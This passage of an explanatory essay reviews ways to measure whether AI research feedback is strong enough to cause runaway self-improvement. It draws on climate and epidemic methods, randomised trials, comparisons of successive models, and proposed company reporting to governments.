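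The list may also be missing channels. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a reproduction number for AI research that equals f when applied to the Jones equation, and extends it to several companies. AI companies recruit from one another, read the same papers and share software, so an improvement at one can speed up research at the others. Suppose three companies each have an internal feedback of 0.6 and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two. Each company's total is then 1.1, and progress runs away across the industry, although a study of one company's own loop would find only 0.6.

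Adding up the parts still helps show which link most needs study. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Until someone measures that link, the sum cannot show whether f is above or below one.

### Disturbing the system on purpose

Climate scientists can learn from volcanic eruptions because they can measure how much sunlight an eruption blocks, and other influences rarely change as much at the same time. AI companies change their staff, chips, models and methods at once. But unlike climate scientists, they can run an experiment with a control group.

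Besides giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose two other experiments. A company could train models on different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to find out how much progress came from better data. If most of it did, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. The company could also test how well improvements found in small training runs work in larger ones. If they usually carry over, researchers need less computing power to make progress.

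Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well as computing power. Because this would be expensive, they suggest two cheaper versions. One replaces the extra human researchers with AI. The other surveys managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling may be too small a change to learn much from. The table shows how much faster research becomes when only labour increases, for three values of the elasticity of substitution σ, assuming that labour and computing power matter equally at the start. The highest σ is Whitfill and Wu's main estimate. Their other estimate was close to zero.

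| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times as fast | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |

A noisy experiment could hardly distinguish speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.5, but it could distinguish 1.8 from 4.6. Using AI labour saves money and also makes it easier to produce a difference that large, because a company can run ten times as many AI agents for a few teams but can't easily hire ten times as many people.

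Such experiments pose problems that volcanic eruptions don't pose for climate researchers. Teams at the same company share discoveries, so the control group would benefit from the other group's extra resources, and the experiment would underestimate their effect. A few important ideas may account for much of the progress, so a trial would need to include many teams or run for a long time. Ho and Whitfill also concede that testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

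Despite these problems, experiments are the best way to measure the loop share a, because randomisation separates the effect of AI labour from everything else that is changing. They are less suited to measuring r, because a trial lasting a few months can show how much extra research a team does but not how quickly ideas get harder to find over several doublings of software efficiency.

### Comparing successive models

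Epidemiologists can estimate R by counting infections in each generation when they know roughly who infected whom. AI models also come in generations, but each inherits improvements from several earlier models and from people. The closest equivalent to R is how much more each model adds to research than its predecessor did.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this with a randomised trial in which some teams get a more capable model. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7, so f would exceed one only if switching to it made research more than 15 per cent more productive.

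The table applies their formula to five made-up models, each scoring 5 points more than the last.

| Model | Research productivity compared with no AI | Gain over the previous model | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1 times | | |
| 2nd | 1.3 times | 18% | 0.22 |
| 3rd | 1.8 times | 38% | 0.42 |
| 4th | 3.5 times | 94% | 0.86 |
| 5th | 8 times | 129% | 1.07 |

The value of f depends on the gain over the previous model, not on researchers' total productivity. If a sixth model raised productivity from 8 to 10 times, f would fall to 0.29, even though research would be faster. A survey that measures only how much AI helps compared with no AI therefore can't show whether feedback is strengthening, unless someone repeats it for each new model.

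For f to equal one, research productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the 16 points that Claude models gained. The average answer in Anthropic's informal October polls was also about 12, but those answers concerned a more capable model and individual workers, not the company's research as a whole.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that agents have so far picked only low-hanging fruit. A taller robot quickly picks all the apples that were just out of reach, and then the harvest slows down. Similarly, a trial in the first weeks after a new model's release could capture a brief burst of easy improvements and overstate the lasting gain. Trials should therefore continue until the easy improvements have run out, or repeat the measurement later.

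Another difficulty is that faster research teams don't always produce a better successor model. Burtsev's model includes the fraction of each gain that survives evaluation, integration and training. If AI agents generate twice as many promising changes but a company can check only half of them, the next model gains nothing from the extra output.

Researchers can study public contests without company data. METR's *Notes* include an April 2026 study that classified human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Because the contest records each improvement, researchers can trace who contributed what, much as epidemiologists trace contacts. But the contest involves only one small model, and success there may be weak evidence about research on the largest models.

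Burtsev thinks the most informative sign is whether each improvement in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. Comparing successive models measures this directly, so it is the most promising of the epidemic methods for AI. A company only needs to keep the previous model available and assign access at random.

### The imported share

For a disease that keeps arriving from abroad but always dies out, R is the share of cases caught locally. The corresponding number for AI, f, is the share of progress that AI contributes. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and attributed 80 per cent of the increase to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the 2, so f is 0.4 and the gain is 1.67.

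This calculation would give a value below one even during a runaway, because AI's share of progress can't exceed 100 per cent.

| Pace compared with before | f if AI caused 80% of the increase | f if AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 2 times | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The formula also requires nearly all chains to have ended, but the latest AI models have barely begun to contribute to their successors, so 0.4 is too low. The calculation also leaves out the help AI gave to research before the speed-up.

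For AI, though, the error can also make f too high. If part of the speed-up is a one-time boost from better tools, the calculation counts it as feedback. An estimated f of 0.4 could therefore be too low or too high, so the imported-share method cannot test for runaway AI progress.

### Growth curves

Rising infections show that R is above one, but accelerating AI progress doesn't show that f is above one, because growth in staff and chips also contributes heavily. The curve alone could show whether f is above one only if staff and chips stopped growing. If a company held both constant for a year or two and its software kept improving at an increasing rate, f would almost certainly be above one. No leading company is likely to try this voluntarily, but a shortage of chips or money might have a similar effect. Until then, researchers have to subtract the contribution of staff and chips from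 the curve, which requires the same uncertain estimates as adding up the parts.

### What past episodes can show

The Earth's long history helps rule out an f above one in today's climate. Volcanoes, changes in the planet's orbit and variations in sunlight constantly disturb the temperature. If f were above one, any of these disturbances would grow until the climate reached a very different state. The planet has stayed habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so climate scientists can disregard the part of a bell curve for f above one. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because people could only be alive to study a planet that had stayed habitable.

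Decades of AI research also produced no runaway, but that record can't show what happens when AI does most of the work. People did nearly all of that research, so the loop share was close to zero and f would have been below one even with a high r. Records of research in other fields have the same limitation, although they can show how quickly ideas usually get harder to find.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across the American economy. They defined research productivity as the growth rate per researcher and found that it was falling almost everywhere. For example, to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, companies needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The last column converts their estimates into r.

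| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 0.29 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Companies' sales, over three decades | 11.1% | 0.9 |
| Companies' market value, over three decades | 9.2% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have by far the highest r. Chip companies expanded their research very quickly, which used up ideas quickly, but they also got a large improvement for each increase in effort. Although better chips helped engineers design the next ones, progress stayed at about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, so high returns did not cause runaway growth while people did most of the research.

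These results are strong evidence that β is above zero for AI too, because ideas became harder to find in almost every field (one of two measures of cotton research was an exception). They are much weaker evidence about r, which ranges from 0.14 to 5. Predicting r for AI from these results would first require deciding whether AI is more like corn or computer chips.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of runaway growth in the economy. He reasoned that if computers could replace other inputs easily enough, growth would keep accelerating, and several trends would show this early. Productivity growth would speed up, owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and information technology would make up a rising share of capital. Most of his tests were negative, and productivity growth in particular was not accelerating.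 The shares of capital and information technology had risen, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

His data predate today's AI systems, and an explosion inside AI companies could begin long before it affected national statistics. The same tests would be more useful on data from inside a company. If AI can easily replace human researchers and experiments, the share of research spending that goes to running AI should rise towards 100 per cent as AI gets cheaper. If people or experiments are the bottleneck, that share should level off or fall. One figure suggests that AI's share of research resources is already rising rapidly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company did not disclose the share itself, which could still be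 small if it started near zero.

### Early-warning signals

A system with strong feedback recovers slowly from small disturbances. Suppose that without feedback, a disturbance fades to 37 per cent in one year. With a feedback gain of f, the system's restoring force is only 1 − f times as strong, so the same recovery takes 1/(1 − f) years. New disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, and the fluctuations become larger and last longer.

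| f | Time to recover | Share of a disturbance left after one year | Variance of the fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 37% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 90% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 99% | 100 |

Scientists call this critical slowing down. They look for it in the variance and the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each observation resembles the one before. If both rise for a long time, f may be approaching one. The method is attractive because it doesn't require a list of feedbacks or an estimate of the outside push.

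Rising autocorrelation has a mixed record as an early-warning signal in climate science. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos et al., 2008) examined eight abrupt shifts in ancient climates and found that autocorrelation had risen before all of them. But *Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) found no such signal before the sudden warmings of the last ice age. A large random disturbance can push a system over a threshold even when the feedback gain f has not changed, and no early-warning signal can predict that.

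The method is even less reliable for predicting dates. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used it to estimate that a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents would collapse around the middle of this century. Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the same method gives dates thousands of years apart, depending on which temperature records and assumptions a researcher chooses (*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*).

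In epidemiology, the signal is that outbreaks become longer and more variable as R approaches one from below. Harris, Hay and Drake (2020) found such signals in hospital records from Kericho, Kenya, before malaria returned there. For COVID-19, O'Brien and Clements (2021) found that the signals' reliability varied from wave to wave. Cases rose quickly when governments lifted restrictions, which left little time for a signal to build up.

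The method needs a long series of measurements and an f that changes slowly compared with the recovery time. AI has neither. Leading companies release only a few models a year, each company has changed its methods repeatedly, and benchmarks stop being useful before they can provide a long record. Progress also doesn't fluctuate around a steady level, so a researcher would first have to remove the trend, and the result would depend on which trend they chose.

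Burtsev's model shows how slow the signal could be. Near the threshold, a company's extra lead in software grows or shrinks at a yearly rate of about

βg × (f − 1)/(1 + βg × f × T),

where T is the generation time in years. With the earlier estimate of 0.93 for βg and a generation time of six months, half of the lead would be gone after 11 years if f were 0.9. If f were 1.1, the lead would double in 11 years. Companies will have changed their methods many times by then, so early-warning signals are not a practical test for AI.

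### Combining the evidence

Climate scientists narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining several weak lines of evidence whose main errors were largely unrelated. If two independent estimates of f each have a standard error of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 0.21. If half of each estimate's variance comes from a mistake they share, the standard error of the average is 0.26. Adding more estimates with the same mistake can't reduce it below 0.21, so a hundred of them would be no better than two independent ones.

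Much of the evidence on AI comes from the same sources. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index and research productivity with a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR used Anthropic's version of that index and also interviewed Anthropic's staff. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour starts from METR's result, and the polls she compares it with are also from Anthropic. Several estimates of r rely on the same figures for staff growth and software progress. If the index exaggerates recent improvement, or if Anthropic is unusual, most of these estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

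The researchers overlap too. Whitfill is an author of three of the main studies, and both he and Tom Cunningham work at METR. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment shortly before selling shares to the public. These ties don't make the results wrong, and METR openly criticized Anthropic's redactions. But a second METR assessment of Anthropic would add less than a different group's assessment of another company.

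Some evidence is more independent: researchers can estimate r from computer chess without using the index or any AI company's data, and can measure productivity in randomised trials without relying on people's impressions. METR's *Notes* also list an August 2026 study of whether public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms have accelerated. But each of these measures a different part of the loop. Ice ages and the modern warming record both give estimates of the same number, climate sensitivity, so researchers can multiply the probabilities. An estimate of r from chess and an estimate of productivity from a trial are two factors of f, so multiplying them adds up their errors instead of averaging them out.

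### A loop that changes its own parameters

A more basic objection to the comparison with climate and epidemics is that AI research changes the process that produces AI, whereas warming doesn't change the laws of physics and infections don't usually change the virus substantially. A new model may take over tasks that people used to do, make experiments cheaper or open up a new field of ideas. The loop share, r and the generation time could all change as a result, so an f measured today might not help predict next year's.

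Burtsev replies that the threshold is local, meaning it shows whether a small improvement would grow or fade under present conditions, even if those conditions don't last. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already use f and the reproduction number this way, even though f changes as ice melts and an epidemic lowers its reproduction number by making people immune.

He illustrates the point with a model in which progress approaches a fixed limit. Feedback strengthens as AI gradually takes over research and weakens as ideas become harder to find. He assumes that AI reaches broad human-level ability halfway to the limit and far exceeds that level 80 per cent of the way there. The middle two columns follow from his formula.

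| Scenario | f at the start | Highest f | Years to human level | Years to far beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak feedback | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| Just above the threshold | 0.75 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| Strong | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8 | 11 |
| Very strong | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

In the third scenario, f starts below one, rises slightly above it and falls below it again well before AI reaches human level. A researcher who measured f only at the start would miss the runaway, and one who measured it only at the peak would expect the runaway to last. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts.

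The reply works only if researchers can measure f faster than it changes. In the climate, f takes decades or centuries to change appreciably. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. A precise experiment that took a year would be out of date by the time it finished. Quick measurements repeated with every new model would be more useful, even if each one were less precise. Epidemiologists made the same choice when they began to estimate R from daily case counts instead of waiting for an outbreak to end.

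### Measurements for companies and governments

Most of the missing data exist only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending, and how much their models contribute to research. Spending data would help even without a count of researchers or chips, because growth in research input equals growth in total spending minus the rise in prices. If spending grew by 100 per cent a year and the price of the same mix of staff and computing power fell by 10 per cent, research input would grow about 2.2-fold.

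In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures and rate how hard each would be to collect. Companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they have, how they use their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work, and randomised comparisons of people with and without AI would take even more. The proposal also covers safety, including how often AI systems subvert their instructions and whether people still review important decisions.

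Each measurement would help to estimate a different part of the loop.

| Measurement | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency, and the training compute of recent models | Returns to research, r |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | r and the loop share, a |
| How researchers divide their time among tasks | Which work still depends on people |
| Progress by teams with randomly assigned labour and computing power | Whether experiments are a bottleneck |
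| Research productivity with a new model and with the previous one | f from one generation to the next |
| Length of training runs and of the whole development cycle | Generation time |

Chan and colleagues, who wrote about policy responses to an intelligence explosion, want governments to consider making such reports mandatory. They note that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover how AI companies use AI internally or don't specify what to measure. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, and would cover possible bottlenecks, the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress. Governments could also place independent auditors inside some companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives a reason for urgency in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026: faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what AI can do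 and to test safeguards.

Companies will resist publishing some of this, as Anthropic's redactions showed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies report confidentially and that governments publish only industry-wide totals where necessary. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the company closest to the threshold, much as a national R of 0.78 for measles hid the outbreaks in New York. Regulators would therefore need each company's figures and some measure of how quickly improvements spread between companies.
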